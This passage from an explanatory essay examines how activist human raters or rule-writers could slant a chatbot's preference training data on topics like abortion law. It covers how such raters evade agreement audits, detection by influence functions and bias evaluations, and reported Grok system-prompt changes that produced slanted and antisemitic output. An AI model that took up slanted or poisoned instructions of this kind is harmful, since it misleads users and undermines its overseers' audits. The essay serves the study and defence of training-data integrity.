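On items where honest raters are evenly split, an activist agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, so an audit of agreement rates won't reveal the activist. These are also the items where a single rater has the most influence.

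Real activists would usually be a little easier to find than the first row implies. Pairs of answers also differ in ways unrelated to the cause, and honest raters will often agree because one answer is better written. An activist who ignores writing quality will therefore stand out. A careful activist could vote for the better answer when the difference is obvious, but would then have fewer chances to promote the cause.

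A better audit would count how often each rater picks the more discouraging answer. If honest raters pick it half the time and one rater always does, about eight comparisons are enough to notice. Someone would first have to mark which answer is more discouraging. This seems feasible, since Ouyang and colleagues already had contractors record whether each answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment.

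Neither audit can distinguish a liar from an honest dissenter. A rater who sincerely thinks that a good answer about abortion should mention adoption may vote the same way every time. Munir and colleagues criticize platforms for judging annotators by past accuracy, speed and how rarely they disagree with others, because this treats cultural differences as random error. They cite research in which annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. A topic audit on hate speech could single out these annotators, even though they may understand the insults best.

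A company should therefore investigate a flagged rater before dismissing them. If the disputed label concerns the abortion statute, a reviewer can show the rater the text and ask why they chose B. If it concerns tone, it may be impossible to establish whether the rater was honest, but the company can still limit the damage. For instance, it could cap each rater at 1% of the labels on a sensitive topic, a share that had only a modest effect in the earlier arithmetic. The cap applies equally to liars and dissenters, so the company doesn't have to accuse anyone, but it requires at least 100 raters on each such topic, which a company may not have if the topic needs lawyers.

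### Tracing a slant back to its source

A company can also look for a slant in the trained model and trace it back to the raters. Ouyang and colleagues did something loosely similar when they divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group they had not trained on 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had. This suggests that the reward models did not depend heavily on any one group's quirks. But these figures are averages across all subjects, so they could easily hide a slant on 2% of the prompts.

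The most direct test of one rater's effect would be to train the model twice, with and without that person's labels, and compare its answers about abortion. Doing this for each of ten thousand contractors would take too much computation to be practical. An *influence function* approximates the comparison by estimating how a trained model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied this method to reward models and found that it could detect complex labeler biases in preference data and help guide non-expert labelers toward experts' judgments.

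A company that knows who made each label could look for activists, which that research did not do, by adding up the estimates for each rater. In the earlier example, one rater supplies 200 of the 2,000 labels on abortion law and always favors the discouraging answer, while the others split evenly. Each of that rater's labels raises the discouraging answer's score relative to the plain one by only about 0.001, which looks no different from an honest label, but together they raise it by 0.2. An honest rater's 200 labels mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 0.014 in either direction, one-fourteenth of the activist's total.

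This gives the company a reason to look at the person's work, but a sincere partisan who rated the same way would get the same total. The estimate also covers only the reward model, not the finished chatbot.

Companies can test the finished chatbot for political bias without tracing that bias to individual raters. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political perspectives. The model GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including personal opinions and one-sided coverage. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models, since replaced, scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias.

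A test like this should expose a strong slant on abortion, whether it came from one activist, many honest raters or a bad guideline. But an average across topics, like a rater's overall record, can hide a slant on one topic. If the bias score on one of the 100 topics rose by 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.002. The estimate for real conversations is even less informative about a rare subject. If one response in 20,000 concerned abortion law and all of those responses were slanted, they would still make up less than 0.01% of the total.

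The test's topics came from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting, so the test might miss a slant toward a cause outside American party politics. The grader could also miss a slant it shares, if the same raters helped train it.

### The people who write the rules

Audits compare raters with one another or with the rules, so they cannot catch a slant in the rules themselves. xAI may be an example. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, Business Insider reported that xAI told internal reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

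This is a second-hand account, and "challenge" might mean only that tutors had to demand good evidence. But if tutors challenged progressive answers and not conservative ones, their ratings would push Grok to the right even if every criticism was fair. Tutors who followed such an instruction would not be misreporting, but a progressive tutor who knowingly ignored it to protect answers they liked would be misreporting, even if the chatbot became more balanced as a result.

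A slanted instruction can matter even if it changes each rater's behavior only slightly. If it makes every rater choose a discouraging answer 55% of the time instead of 50%, then by the earlier arithmetic it has the same effect on the reward model as one activist who supplies a tenth of the topic's labels and always chooses the discouraging answer. An audit of agreement between raters would also miss the change, because two raters would agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

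Some instructions go directly to the chatbot in a *system prompt*, the text it receives before a user's message. A change to this prompt can affect every conversation at once, with no further training and no other raters to dilute its effect. Grok's system prompt changed in politically important ways at least three times in 2025.

The first change was the unapproved line in February that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that, according to xAI's Igor Babuschkin, the employee who added it had come from OpenAI, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had thought the change would help. Babuschkin also said that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. xAI had an interest in blaming an individual, and its account doesn't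 establish whether the employee had a political motive or just wanted to please Musk.

In May, Grok began bringing up white genocide on X, Musk's social network, when no one had asked about it. xAI again blamed an "unauthorized" change and said it would publish Grok's system prompts from then on, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

In July, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that the company told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Czopek (2025) adds in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the new instructions encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, and that Grok afterward posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

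xAI's own explanation, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, blamed a few lines of text, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Its engineers found them through experiments, including ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes.

These cases strengthen the view that rule-writers matter more than raters. A few sentences visibly changed what a widely used chatbot told people about politics, and no rater is known to have done the same. The comparison is not entirely fair, because users would find a rater's slant much harder to notice than a line in Grok's instructions. The cases also involve system prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of slanted labeling guidelines.

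The February and May changes also complicate the distinction between rule-writers and lone insiders. If xAI's account is right, one person made the February change, acting without permission as an activist rater would. That person had far more effect than a rater could because they could edit the system prompt. Controlling who can change the instructions may therefore be more urgent than auditing raters for a company worried about activist insiders.

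Other companies' rules may be harder for one person to change. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, but that people from many departments approve the final version and dozens have written parts of it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic trains its models against a written "constitution" of principles. The people who write those principles therefore directly influence training. The more detailed guides that raters use daily could have far fewer writers. A contractor who quietly rewrote one paragraph of such a guide could slant the work of hundreds of honest colleagues.
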